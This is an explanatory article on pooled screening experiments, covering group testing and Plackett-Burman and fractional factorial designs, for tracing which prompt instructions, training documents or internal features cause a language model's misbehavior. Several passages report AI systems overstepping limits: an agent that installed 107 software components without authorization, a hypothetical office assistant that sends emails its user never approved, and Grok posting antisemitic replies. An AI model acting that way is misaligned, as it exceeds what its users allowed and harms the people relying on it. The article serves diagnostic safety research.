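# Pooled Screening Designs for Finding the Few Causes of a Model's Misbehavior

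## What is a pooled screening experiment on a model?

Pooled screening is a method for finding the few causes of an outcome among many suspects. The experimenter switches suspects on and off in groups, records how the outcome changes, and uses those changes to work out which suspects are responsible. The method comes from blood testing and engineering. In experiments on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write and carry out tasks, the outcome is some misbehavior, such as a hateful reply or an email that nobody approved. The suspects are things an investigator can remove or put back: documents in the training data, parts of the prompt (the text the model receives), or features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that stand for something recognizable.

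Elon Musk's company xAI ran a well-known search of this kind in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. An update had added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" (an ablation is a test with something removed) and identified three lines as responsible. The page *groks instructies* reproduces the company's full statement, which lists eleven added instructions. One of the three lines told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. The other two were under the heading "Formatting", where a reader would be unlikely to look first, and asked for replies that matched the tone of a post and sounded human and engaging. xAI did not say how many tests it ran or whether any one of the three lines was enough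 to cause the behavior alone.

Often nobody runs an experiment to find the causes of a model's misbehavior. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an AI agent at a university lab that installed 107 software components without authorization. The lab's head had forwarded it an article about the tool for discussion. The agent's guidelines included instructions to ask first about anything uncertain, and also to "Be resourceful before asking". The agent had unrestricted access to the command line, had recommended the same tool six hours earlier, and had just received an ambiguous "continué" from the lab's head. Any of these might have mattered, alone or together. Cuadros and Maiga conclude that one incident is not enough to separate their effects, and that doing so would require varying the content the agent saw while holding everything else constant.

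### Eleven instructions, tested one at a time

A made-up case is easier to work with. An office assistant has access to a user's email and calendar. Its system prompt, the standing text it receives before any user writes to it, contains eleven instructions:

1. Reply in the user's language.
2. Keep answers under 200 words.
3. Write dates in the company's format.
4. Be resourceful before you ask the user anything.
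5. Name the file that each fact comes from.
6. Do not discuss competitors' prices.
7. Address the user by first name.
8. Summarize long threads before answering them.
9. Finish every task in a single turn.
10. Say when you are unsure.
11. Close with a list of next steps.

The assistant sometimes sends emails that the user has not approved, and one or two of its instructions cause this. Each instruction is a *candidate*, or *factor*, which is something that might cause the misbehavior and that the investigator can switch on or off. There are *n* = 11 candidates, and an unknown number of them, *k*, cause the misbehavior. The assumption that *k* is small is called *sparsity*. In a *run*, the investigator sets each candidate on or off, trains or queries the model with that setting, and measures its behavior. Here a run could be 100 conversations under the same set of instructions. The *response*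 is the measured outcome, in this case the share of conversations in which the assistant sends an unapproved email. In other studies it is a yes or no, or the log-probability that the model gives to a particular bad output.

The obvious procedure is to start from a prompt with none of the eleven instructions, under which the assistant behaves, and add one instruction at a time. Including the baseline, this takes 12 runs, or 1,200 conversations. Each addition is an *inclusion test*, in which the investigator adds something to a clean baseline and checks whether the misbehavior appears. The investigator can also use *removal tests*, taking something out of the full prompt and checking whether the misbehavior stops. That series also takes 12 runs.

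Either series can miss the causes. Suppose instructions 4 and 9 are *joint causes*, which produce the behavior only when both are present, and then in 40% of conversations. Adding instructions one at a time finds nothing. If they are instead *redundant causes*, each enough alone, deleting instructions one at a time finds nothing, because the other still triggers the emails. Running both series covers these two cases but not every case. If any two out of three instructions are enough, for example, no single addition starts the behavior and no single deletion stops it. Trying every possible setting would cover every case, but it would take 2¹¹ = 2,048 runs.

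Testing instructions one at a time also wastes data. Each verdict rests on comparing 100 conversations with 100 others, and the remaining thousand contribute nothing to it. If an instruction raises the rate of unapproved emails from 2% to 8%, the investigator should expect counts of about 2 and 8, a difference that chance can easily hide.

In each run of a pooled experiment, the investigator switches on a whole set of candidates, called the *pool*, or, in a removal test, takes the set out together. With twelve runs, each of the eleven instructions can be on in six runs and off in the other six. The total is still 1,200 conversations, but each instruction now has 600 conversations with it on to compare against 600 with it off. The difference between those two averages estimates the instruction's *main effect*, which is the average change in the response when one candidate is switched on, taken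 over the settings of the others.

The joint causes now become visible. Half of the runs with instruction 4 also contain instruction 9, so the rate averages 20% with instruction 4 and zero without it. Instruction 9 shows the same 20-point effect. So does each redundant cause, since the rate averages 40% with it and 20% without it. The main effects therefore point to the right instructions in both cases, but they cannot distinguish joint causes from redundant ones. With so few runs, an instruction that has no effect can also appear to have one. If it happened to be on in two of the three runs containing both joint causes, it would appear to raise the rate by nearly 7 points. Statisticians call such mixing of effects *aliasing*.

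### Blood tests and proximity fuses

Pooling began with the American draft of the Second World War, when every man called up had a blood test for syphilis and nearly all the tests came back negative. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing the blood of a few men, such as five, and testing the mixture. A negative result clears all five, and after a positive one the laboratory tests each man separately. Pools of eleven would save 80% of the tests if 1% of the men were infected, but even the best pool size would save only 1% if 30% were infected. Dorfman wrote that the scheme is worthwhile only when the defect is rare and testing a group is cheaper than testing its members one by one.

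This proposal grew into the field of group testing. In the standard form described in *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026), *k* of *n* items are defective, and a test is positive if its pool contains at least one defective item. The survey distinguishes *adaptive* designs, in which each pool can depend on earlier results, from *non-adaptive* designs, which fix all the pools in advance so that the tests can run in parallel. Dorfman's scheme is adaptive because the retests depend on the first round's results.

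The other line of work came from wartime engineering. Box and Bisgaard (1992), in *What Can You Find Out from 12 Experimental Runs?*, recount that the English statisticians Robin Plackett and Peter Burman needed to study many variables at once while developing an anti-aircraft proximity fuse. They published their designs in 1946. The twelve-run version handles up to eleven factors and is the one described above for the eleven instructions. The design works because it is balanced. In the six runs where one factor is on, every other factor is on three times and off three times, so the others cancel out of the comparison if effects simply add. IUPAC's *Plackett−Burman design*, an entry in the chemists' official glossary, defines the design by this balance between pairs. Box and Bisgaard apply it to data on surface defects in car instrument panels, where three of the ten suspected factors stood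 out clearly from the noise.

In group testing, each run shows whether the pool contains any culprit, yes or no. If the assistant behaves with instructions 1 to 6 added to a clean prompt, the investigator can rule out all six at once. In a Plackett-Burman design, each run turns on about half of the factors, probably including culprits, and measures a quantity such as a rate. No single run can rule out a factor, so the investigator uses averages over all the runs to find which factors change that quantity.

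The pools differ in size for the same reason. A yes-or-no test is informative only if a fair share of pools test negative, so the rarer the causes, the larger the pool can be. Group testing can also use far fewer runs than there are candidates when the causes are rare, whereas a Plackett-Burman design needs at least one more run than it has factors. The two approaches overlap, though, since Dorfman also sketched a version for batches of chemicals, in which the measured impurity of a pool is the average over its members.

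### Documents, prompt parts and internal features

The tests an investigator can practically run depend on the kind of candidate, and parts of a prompt are the easiest to test. In *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a large collection of prompts taken from software code, the average prompt has 6.85 blocks of instructions, though some contain up to 155 separate rules. In the 407 system prompts from 62 vendors covered by *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), operational detail takes up far more of the text than language about values or refusals, so an investigator who checked only the lines about values would skip most of the candidates.

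In a screening experiment on a prompt, each run is a batch of model calls. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, screened 15 optional prompt instructions in 21 runs of 200 mathematics problems each, or 4,200 calls per design. Their response was the share of correct answers, a stand-in for any kind of misbehavior.

Training documents are at the other extreme, because the direct way to learn what a set of them does to a model is to train the model with and without them and then query it. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) point to the compute this takes as the reason the number of runs matters so much when the candidates are data. Testing ten thousand documents one at a time would require ten thousand training runs.

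When the possible causes are a model's internal features, there are many to test, but each run takes little compute. Researchers usually obtain the features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. The autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) have 16,000 or 262,000 features each. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides 64,000 features for each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, more than two million in all. Only 50 or 100 per layer are active at a given point in a text, which greatly reduces the number of possible causes for any one output.

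| Candidate | Typical number | Cost of one run | Cost of testing each alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training documents | Thousands in a small training set, millions or more in a large one | One training of the model, then a batch of calls | Thousands of trainings or more |
| Prompt parts | About 7 on average, sometimes over 100 | A batch of calls, often a few hundred | One batch per part, usually affordable |
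| Internal features | Tens or hundreds of thousands per layer | As little as one forward pass (a single computation from input to output) | Up to millions of forward passes |

For a short prompt, then, pooling gives better evidence from the same number of calls. An experiment on documents may not be feasible without it.

### Four conditions

Pooled screening depends on the causes being few. Xie and colleagues call this principle effect sparsity and note that it has long guided Plackett-Burman and similar designs. Real cases may not meet this condition. In Grok's case, three of the eleven added instructions caused the misbehavior. At that rate, 27%, Dorfman's scheme would save less than a tenth of the tests.

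Interactions must also stay manageable. An *interaction* occurs when one candidate's effect depends on whether others are present. Kang and colleagues give an example from a model that rates the sentiment of film reviews. In "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" each count as strongly negative but together count as strongly positive, and deleting "never" changes the score from +0.98 to −0.96. If instructions 4 and 9 cause the misbehavior only together, a group test that puts them in different pools will find nothing in either pool, and the investigator will wrongly rule out both. Plackett-Burman designs are less vulnerable to this problem, but interactions can still distort their results. Box and Bisgaard call it risky to assume that only main effects matter, and the statistician Torbeck, in *placket burman designs*, recommends the designs where interactions between two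 factors are absent or small. Prompts may well not meet that condition. Cuadros and Maiga interpret their incident as an interaction in which the forwarded article gave the general push toward initiative enough weight to override a specific order not to install the tool.

Test results can also be noisy. Dorfman deliberately ignored blood-test errors in his calculation, but Aldridge and colleagues note that many healthy samples can dilute an infected one until the test misses it. With a language model, the same prompt can produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time, and the bad answers may be very rare. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of simulated work situations to see which made models take actions that people would disapprove of. Their first tests typically produced no such actions, so they reworked the situations to provoke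 them and then collected more than 600,000 samples. Instructions to act independently, or not to, were among the strongest influences, so it is reasonable to suspect instruction 4.

Finally, the investigator must be able to switch each candidate without breaking the input. The assistant's eleven instructions meet this requirement, since any subset of them is a usable prompt. A line such as "use the format described above" would not, because it makes no sense once the format is gone. Järviniemi and colleagues found it hard to design situations in which all 12 of their factors could vary meaningfully and independently, and they believe this was the main limit on how many different situations they could study. Xie and colleagues kept every prompt to exactly three of their 15 instructions, partly because too many at once tend to confuse a model. Training documents are easy to leave out. Internal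 features may not meet the requirement, because switching off a large pool of them can put the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. A change in its behavior may then reflect the damage more than the role of any feature in the pool.

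## How does group testing find a few causes in few tests?

In the simplest model of group testing, all four of these conditions hold exactly. A few of the *n* candidates are causes, each cause can produce the behavior alone, and nothing else affects the result. An inclusion test is then positive exactly when its pool contains a cause. Removal tests follow the same rule when the behavior needs all of its causes, because removing any one of them stops it.

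The test counts in this model come from proofs and arithmetic, not from experiments on language models. Suppose 3 of 1,000 training documents cause some misbehavior. Testing each document alone takes 1,000 tests, and pooling can cut this to about 30.

### The counting bound

Any three of the 1,000 documents could be the culprits, which gives C(1000, 3) = 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000 possible sets. A series of *T* yes-or-no tests has at most 2^*T* possible patterns of results, and the investigator cannot tell apart two sets that would produce the same pattern. To identify any *k* culprits among *n* documents, 2^*T* must therefore be at least C(*n*, *k*), so *T* must be at least log₂ C(*n*, *k*). That is 27.3 here, so no method can guarantee the right answer with fewer than 28 tests, even if it chooses each pool after seeing the earlier results.

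Accepting some risk of error saves few tests. Aldridge and colleagues give a version of the bound in which the chance of finding *k* causes among *n* candidates with *T* tests is at most 2^*T* / C(*n*, *k*). For three causes among 1,000 candidates, that is 81% with 27 tests, 10% with 24 and 0.6% with 20. The minimum number of tests grows slowly with the number of candidates, though. For three causes among a million documents, the bound is only 58 tests.

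A yes-or-no test provides a full bit of information only if both results are equally likely. When 3 of 1,000 documents are causes, a test of a single document is negative 99.7% of the time and provides about 0.03 bits on average. A good pool is therefore large enough to test positive about half the time.

### Choosing each pool after seeing the last result

Dorfman's scheme, described above for blood tests, is the simplest adaptive method. With pools of *s* documents, the first stage takes *n*/*s* tests. At most *k* pools are positive, so retesting their members takes at most *ks* more. The total, *n*/*s* + *ks*, is smallest when the two terms are equal, at *s* = √(*n*/*k*), where it is 2√(*nk*). For the 1,000 documents, the best size is about 18, but after rounding, pools of 20 do just as well. They take 50 tests and up to 60 retests, or at most 110 in all.

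Binary splitting, which grew out of work by the statisticians Sobel and Groll in the 1950s, does much better. The investigator tests all 1,000 documents together and, if the result is positive, tests 500 of them. If that result is positive too, the investigator splits those 500 again; otherwise a cause must be among the other 500, which can be split without being tested first. Ten halvings isolate one cause. The investigator sets it aside and repeats the process with the remaining 999, stopping when a test of everything left is negative. Finding three causes takes at most 34 tests, 11 for each cause plus the final check. The investigator doesn't need to know *k* in advance.

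But the early tests in each round yield little information, because with three causes present, a random half of the documents is positive seven times out of eight. Hwang's generalized binary splitting (1972) avoids this by starting with a smaller pool, whose size is the largest power of two that does not exceed (*n* − *k* + 1)/*k*, which is 256 here. Such a pool contains a cause about 59% of the time. A negative result clears all 256 documents, and after a positive result, eight halvings find a cause. The investigator then removes the documents whose status is settled, updates *n* and *k*, and picks a new pool size.

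If there are at most three causes, Hwang's method needs at most 29 tests, one more than the counting bound. It saves more tests over plain binary splitting when there are more causes. With 30 causes among the 1,000 documents, binary splitting can take 331 tests and Hwang's method 209, while the counting bound is 191.

### Fixing all the pools in advance

A non-adaptive design has two parts: a list of pools, and a decoder, which is a rule for working out the causes from the results. The office assistant's eleven instructions are few enough to decode by hand. Suppose that instructions 4 and 9 are each enough to make it send unapproved emails, and that the investigator runs these six pools:

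| Pool | Instructions added to the clean prompt | Unapproved emails? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 5, 10 | No |
| B | 3, 6, 8, 11 | No |
| C | 1, 4, 6, 7 | Yes |
| D | 2, 4, 8, 10 | Yes |
| E | 3, 5, 9, 11 | Yes |
| F | 7, 8, 9, 10 | Yes |

The decoder COMP (combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit) rules out every item that appears in a negative pool and labels the rest as causes. Pools A and B are negative, which rules out eight instructions and leaves 4, 7 and 9. COMP labels all three as causes, although instruction 7 is not one.

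DD (definite defectives) begins the same way, then looks for positive pools with only one suspect left. The only suspect in pool D is 4, and the only one in pool E is 9, so both must be causes. Instruction 7 appears only in pools C and F, which each also contain a proven cause, so the results would be the same whether or not 7 was a cause. DD classifies it as not a cause because causes are rare, and here that is correct. Testing instruction 7 alone would show whether it is a cause, for a total of seven tests instead of eleven.

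When tests are noiseless, COMP's list includes every real cause but may also include candidates that aren't causes, while DD's list includes only real causes but may miss some. An investigator can apply both decoders to the same results without running more tests. Any candidate on COMP's list but not on DD's is unresolved.

### How large should random pools be?

For larger problems, the usual approach is to fill the pools at random, putting each candidate into each pool with probability *p*. If there are *k* causes, a pool is then negative with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. This probability is one half when *p* is close to ln 2 / *k*, or 0.69/*k*. For three causes, the exact value of *p* rounds to 0.21, which gives pools of about 206 documents.

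COMP works best with somewhat larger pools because it uses only the negative ones, and a larger negative pool clears more documents. The chance that a given pool clears a given innocent document is *p*(1 − *p*)^*k*, which is highest at *p* = 1/(*k* + 1). With three causes, the best *p* is 0.25 and the chance is 10.5%. After *T* pools, the expected number of innocent documents not yet cleared is 997 × 0.8945^*T*. This falls below 0.05 at 89 pools, so COMP then gives exactly the right answer at least 95% of the time. After 60 pools, an average of 1.2 innocent documents remain uncleared. DD can usually identify the causes from there, and a rough estimate is that it needs 60 pools for the same reliability.

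Better designs and decoders reduce these numbers. Assigning candidates to pools independently at random leaves some candidates in too few pools. *Performance of group testing algorithms with near-constant tests-per-item* (2016) shows that, in large problems, putting every candidate in nearly the same number of pools cuts the number of tests COMP and DD need by 23.4%. The ideal decoder looks for the smallest set of candidates that explains all the results, but this takes too much computation when there are many candidates. In simulations with 500 items and 10 defectives, Aldridge and colleagues found that two faster approximations did almost as well as this exhaustive search. DD was not far behind, and COMP was clearly worse.

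### Designs that cannot fail

Random pools can, by chance, lead COMP to a wrong answer. An investigator who wants certainty needs a *k*-disjunct design, in which, for any *k* candidates and any other candidate, at least one pool contains the other candidate and none of the *k*. If there are no more than *k* causes, every candidate that is not a cause then appears in some negative pool, so COMP is always right.

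Kautz and Singleton showed in the 1960s how to build such designs from error-correcting codes. Their approach divides the 1,000 documents into 11 pools in seven different ways, so that any two documents share at most two pools. Three causes can then make at most six of another document's seven pools positive, so at least one is negative and rules that document out as a cause. The design uses 77 pools of about 91 documents each, fewer than COMP needs with independent random pools.

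For a design that is guaranteed to find all *k* causes, the number of tests grows roughly with the square of *k*. According to a bound that Aldridge and colleagues cite, such a design needs at least 831 tests to find any 30 causes among 1,000 candidates. COMP with independent random pools would need almost as many, 814, for the same 95% assurance, while Hwang's adaptive method needs at most 209.

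### What is the best a fixed design can do?

*Optimal group testing* (Coja-Oghlan, Gebhard and colleagues, 2019) established how many tests are needed when all the pools are chosen in advance, for large problems in which causes are rare and a small chance of error is acceptable. Finding *k* causes among *n* candidates takes the larger of *k* log₂(*n*/*k*) and *k* log₂ *k* / ln 2 tests. The first expression, which is approximately the counting bound, is larger as long as *k* is below about *n*^0.409, or 17 causes among 1,000 candidates. Up to that point, choosing all the pools in advance requires almost no extra tests, at least in theory. Kang and colleagues rely on this result for their group-testing method for finding interactions among a model's inputs, which has a guarantee when no interaction involves more than about *n*^0.409 of the *n* inputs.

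Above that point, a fixed design needs more tests than an adaptive one because some causes hide others. If every pool containing a cause also contains another cause, the predicted results would be the same if the first were not a cause. Preventing this for all *k* causes takes *k* log₂ *k* / ln 2 tests, whichever pools the investigator chooses. An adaptive investigator can remove each cause after finding it, so it no longer hides the others.

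Aldridge and colleagues describe an "all-or-nothing" threshold for large random designs in which half the pools are positive. Slightly more than *k* log₂(*n*/*k*) tests are enough to identify nearly all the causes, but with slightly fewer, no decoder can identify more than a tiny fraction of them. An investigator who can run only half the necessary tests would therefore do better to use them all on a random half of the candidates, which would find about half the causes.

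*Optimal Non-Adaptive Group Testing with One-Sided Error Guarantees* (2025) notes that accepting a few mistakes usually doesn't change how the number of tests grows, but can reduce the number by a significant constant factor. For an investigator who plans to read the suspect documents anyway, a shortlist containing all the causes and a few documents that aren't causes may be good enough.

### Fewer tests or fewer rounds?

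The methods compare as follows for finding three causes among 1,000 documents. A round is a batch of tests that can run at the same time.

| Method | Tests | Rounds | Finds all the causes and nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each document alone | 1,000 | 1 | Always |
| Dorfman's scheme, pools of 20 | At most 110 | 2 | Always |
| Binary splitting | At most 34 | Up to 34 | Always |
| Hwang's method | At most 29 | Up to 29 | Always, if there are at most 3 causes |
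| Random pools with COMP | 89 | 1 | At least 95% of the time |
| Random pools with DD | About 60 | 1 | About 95% of the time |
| 3-disjunct design with COMP | 77 | 1 | Always, if there are at most 3 causes |
| Random pools, then each suspect alone | About 55 on average | 2 | Always |

If each test is a training run that takes a day, Hwang's method could take 29 days. The disjunct design's 77 pools would take one day on enough machines, but would use more than twice as much computing. When testing parts of a prompt, a run may take only minutes, so waiting for each result matters less and the adaptive methods are more attractive.

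The last row of the table is a compromise. The investigator tests 40 random pools at once and rules out every document in the negative pools. This leaves the three causes and, on average, about 12 other documents. Testing those 15 or so individually brings the total to about 55 tests. Dorfman's scheme also takes two rounds but can take twice as many tests.

Theory also suggests that looking at the results just once, partway through testing, provides most of the benefit of an adaptive design. Aldridge and colleagues describe a two-round method that approaches the counting bound in large problems, if a small chance of error is acceptable. The first round produces a mostly correct list of *k* suspects. In the second, the investigator tests each suspect alone to rule out those that aren't causes, and at the same time runs a small pooled search through everything else for the few causes the list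 missed. Four rounds are enough to be certain of the result with about the same average number of tests.

### Limits on pool size

The best pools for this example contain about 90 to 256 documents. Pools that large may not be usable when the candidates are internal features or prompt instructions, for the reasons given above. Image recognition provides some evidence on this, though it is only a distant stand-in for misbehavior. Aldridge and colleagues mention work by Liang and Zou, who merged several images and had a neural network check the mixture for a particular kind of object. This worked with pools of up to 16 images, and possibly more.

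A cap on pool size matters most when it is far below the ideal size. If no pool can hold more than 20 candidates, no test can rule out more than 20, so ruling out the 997 candidates that are not causes takes at least 50 tests. Testing 50 pools of 20 and then using binary splitting inside the positive ones takes at most 68 tests. With a cap of 100, the same procedure takes at most 34, the same maximum as binary splitting with no cap.

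### What if the number of causes is unknown?

An investigator will rarely know *k* before starting. Binary splitting does not require it, but random pools do, because *k* determines their size. Aldridge and colleagues give a formula for how a wrong guess affects the number of tests needed in large problems when the decoder is COMP. By this formula, guessing twice the true number of causes increases the number of tests by 21%, and guessing half increases it by 36%. A guess ten times too high multiplies the number of tests by about 4, while a guess ten times too low multiplies it by about 800.

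Guessing too few causes does so much harm because it makes the pools too large. Suppose an investigator expects three causes and puts a quarter of the documents in each pool, but there are really 30. The chance that a pool contains none of them is then about 1 in 5,600, so practically every test is positive and COMP clears no documents. It is safer to guess high and use smaller pools.

The investigator can detect this failure from the length of COMP's list. The list always includes every cause, and with the 3-disjunct design it has more than three documents only when there are more than three causes. DD's list may omit some or all of the causes, but every document on it is still a cause.

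The investigator can also estimate *k* first. One method is to test random pools of increasing size and find the size at which they stop testing negative. If each pool is roughly twice the size of the last, ten pools cover the range for 1,000 candidates, and all ten can run at once. This gives only a rough estimate, but COMP still works well with one.

### When causes are too common

If any subset of the *n* candidates could be the set of causes, there are 2^*n* possibilities, so the counting bound is *n* tests, as many as testing each candidate separately. Pooling can therefore guarantee a saving only if the investigator has reason to believe that the causes are few.

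How few the causes must be for pooling to save many tests depends on whether the design is adaptive. For fixed designs, *Optimal Non-Adaptive Probabilistic Group Testing in General Sparsity Regimes* (2020) places the limit at *k* = *n* ln 2 / log₂ *n*, where *k* is the number of causes and *n* the number of candidates. Above this limit, in large problems, pooling has no reasonable chance of identifying all the causes with substantially fewer tests than testing every candidate alone. The limit is 7% of 1,000 candidates, 5.2% of 10,000 and 3.5% of a million.

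*Individual Testing is Optimal for Nonadaptive Group Testing in the Linear Regime* (2018) proves that if the share of causes stays constant as the number of candidates grows, however small that share is, no fixed design with fewer than *n* tests can make the chance of error approach zero. This limit has little practical importance when causes are rare. At a share of 1%, the formula above does not rule out a saving until there are nearly 10²¹ candidates, far more than any training set contains.

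Adaptive designs remain useful when causes are much more common, and *Rates of Adaptive Group Testing in the Linear Regime* (2019) finds large improvements over fixed designs in some of these cases. For methods that must always be right, mathematicians have proved that pooling saves no tests in the worst case once causes make up 36.9% of the candidates, and they suspect that the true limit is one third. Aldridge and colleagues judge Dorfman's scheme quite effective when about 2% to 25% of items are defective, which is one reason laboratories preferred it for pooled Covid-19 tests.

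Grok's prompt, with three causes among eleven added instructions, falls between those limits. If each of the three lines could cause the misbehavior alone, and xAI had known there were no more than three, Hwang's method would have found them in at most nine tests instead of eleven. Without that knowledge, no method could have guaranteed finding them in fewer than eleven.

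## How do Plackett-Burman and fractional factorial designs measure many factors at once?

Group testing rules out candidates when a test that includes them comes back negative. A Plackett-Burman design instead uses every run to estimate each main effect. The twelve-run version can handle up to eleven factors, which is exactly the number of instructions the office assistant has.

### Building the twelve-run design

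The whole Plackett-Burman design for eleven factors follows from one row of signs, in which plus means on and minus means off:

+ + − + + + − − − + −

In run 1, then, instructions 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10 are on. For run 2, the investigator moves every sign one place to the right and brings the last sign around to the front. Ten such shifts give eleven runs, and in the twelfth everything is off. Chang and Li (2026), in *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications*, print the full table of signs. Here it is for the office assistant, with invented results from 100 conversations per run:

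| Run | Instructions on | Conversations with an unapproved email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 24 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 19 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 35 |
| 5 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 12 |
| 6 | 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11 | 30 |
| 7 | 1, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11 | 6 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 6, 8, 9, 11 | 17 |
| 9 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 9, 10 | 13 |
| 10 | 2, 3, 4, 8, 10, 11 | 23 |
| 11 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 9, 11 | 31 |
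| 12 | none | 3 |

Instruction 4 is on in runs 1, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11, which total 24 + 19 + 35 + 30 + 23 + 31 = 162. The other six runs total 54. The main effect of instruction 4 is the difference between the two averages, (162 − 54)/6 = 18 percentage points. The same calculation gives 10 points for instruction 9. The other nine effects lie between −2.3 and +2.3 points.

In this invented example, the assistant sends unapproved emails in 4% of conversations when every instruction is off. Instruction 4 adds 18 points, instruction 9 adds 10, and any other variation is due to chance. The counts are tidier than real ones, so both estimates are exactly right, whereas real estimates would typically be off by a couple of points.

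### Six times the precision

Let *s*² be the variance of the response in a single run. In the twelve-run design, each effect is the difference between two averages of six runs, so its variance is *s*²/6 + *s*²/6 = *s*²/3. If the investigator instead uses the twelve runs to change one instruction at a time, each effect is the difference between two single runs and has variance 2*s*², six times as much. Matching the first design's precision would mean doing each run six times, for a total of 72. Repeating the baseline more often is more efficient because all eleven comparisons share it, but that plan still takes 56 runs, with 12 for the baseline and 4 for each instruction.

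In a balanced design with *N* runs, the variance of each effect is 4*s*²/*N*, regardless of how many factors the design contains. An investigator with five suspected causes can therefore add six more to the same twelve runs without losing precision on the first five.

Gunter (2018), in *Use Factorial Design To Improve Experimental Reproducibility*, points out a second advantage, which is that a factorial design estimates each factor's effect on average over many settings of the other factors. Changing one factor at a time measures the effect at only one fixed setting of the others.

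The gain in precision matters less when the response hardly varies between repeats, as with the log-probability of a fixed output. Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, tried several methods on two noise-free mathematical functions of 20 inputs. One method changed a single input at a time, starting once with every input low and once with every input high, much like a full series of inclusion tests followed by one of removal tests. It took 42 runs and, with a low enough threshold, identified every active input and no others. Woods and Lewis add that the functions could easily be altered to make the method do much worse.

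### Separating effects from noise

Twelve runs are just enough to estimate eleven effects and an overall average, which leaves nothing for measuring noise. For the office assistant, the investigator can still calculate the noise from the counts, since each run consists of 100 separate conversations. The standard error of each effect, its typical chance error, is about 2.1 points. When an experiment has only one measurement per run, the investigator needs another way to judge which effects are real.

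One way is to leave some columns of the design unused. The Analytical Methods Committee's *Experimental design and optimisation (4)* (2013), a brief for chemists, calls these dummy factors. Nothing changes when a dummy factor goes from off to on, so its apparent effect can only come from noise or from interactions among the real factors. In the brief's eight-run example, which has four real factors and three dummies, the dummies have effects of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, while the one real factor that passes a significance test has an effect of 1.75. The eleven instructions fill every column of the 12-run design, but the 20-run Plackett-Burman design has 19 columns and would leave eight free.

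A half-normal plot needs no dummies. The investigator sorts the effects by size, ignoring their signs, and plots them against the sizes expected from noise alone. Effects due to noise fall near a straight line through the origin, and real effects lie well above its upper end. For the office assistant, a line through the nine small effects would put the two largest at roughly 3 and 4 points, but they are actually 10 and 18.

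The statistician Lenth turned the same idea into a calculation in 1989. For the office assistant it goes as follows:

1. Take the median size of all eleven effects, which is 1.0, and multiply it by 1.5. This gives a first estimate of the noise, 1.5 points.
2. Set aside any effect larger than 2.5 times that estimate, or 3.75 points. This removes instructions 4 and 9.
3. Take the median of the rest, which is again 1.0, and multiply by 1.5. The result, 1.5 points, is the *pseudo-standard error*.

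With eleven effects, an effect must reach about 2.9 times the pseudo-standard error, here 4.3 points, to be significant at the 5% level. Only the effects of instructions 4 and 9 are that large. Both the plot and Lenth's method assume most effects are zero. If many are real, the noise estimate is too high.

### Generators, aliasing and resolution

Plackett-Burman designs are a kind of *fractional factorial design*, which uses a chosen part of all the possible on-off combinations. In a *regular* fractional factorial design, the number of runs is a power of two and a simple rule generates the design. For example, a design for four factors, A to D, can use the eight possible combinations of A, B and C. The investigator writes on as +1 and off as −1, and sets D in each run to the product of the other three. The equation D = ABC is the design's *generator*.

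| Run | A | B | C | D = ABC | AB | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 2 | − | − | + | + | + | + |
| 3 | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| 4 | − | + | + | − | − | − |
| 5 | + | − | − | + | − | − |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| 7 | + | + | − | − | + | + |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + |

Column AB is the product of columns A and B, and it estimates their interaction just as column A estimates the main effect of A. The usual measure of an interaction is half the difference between A's effect with B on and A's effect with B off. Columns AB and CD are identical here, so the estimate is the sum of the two interactions. If the assistant sends more unapproved emails when A and B are both on or both off, the interaction between C and D could equally be the cause. More conversations in the same eight runs would not separate the two interactions, because the columns would still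 be identical.

The investigator can find all the aliased pairs without writing out the table. Any column multiplied by itself gives a column of pluses, written I, so multiplying both sides of D = ABC by D gives I = ABCD, the *defining relation*. To find what an effect is aliased with, the investigator multiplies it by ABCD and strikes out any letter that appears twice. A is therefore aliased with BCD, and AB with CD.

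The lecture notes *Fractional factorial designs* define a design's *resolution* as the number of letters in the shortest term of its defining relation, by custom in Roman numerals. The eight-run design has resolution IV. A higher resolution means that an effect shares its estimate only with interactions among more factors, but it takes more runs:

| Resolution | Main effects can be aliased with | Two-factor interactions can be aliased with | Runs for 11 factors |
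|---|---|---|---|
| III | Two-factor interactions | Main effects | 16 |
| IV | Three-factor interactions | Each other | 32 |
| V | Four-factor interactions | Three-factor interactions | 128 |

An investigator who already suspects one factor can choose a defining relation that keeps its two-factor interactions separate from the others. The lecture notes describe an experiment on steel springs with five factors in 16 runs. Its defining relation, I = BCDE, leaves out factor A, so no two-factor interaction involving A is mixed with another two-factor interaction, but interactions among the other factors are, such as BC with DE.

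*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses the D = ABC design to find which of four components added to an AI coding agent improved its work. The experiment measured a task score, not unsafe behavior. The researchers rejected one-at-a-time tests because these can miss components that help only in combination. They also tested the combination that the main effects predicted would be best, which was not among the original eight runs.

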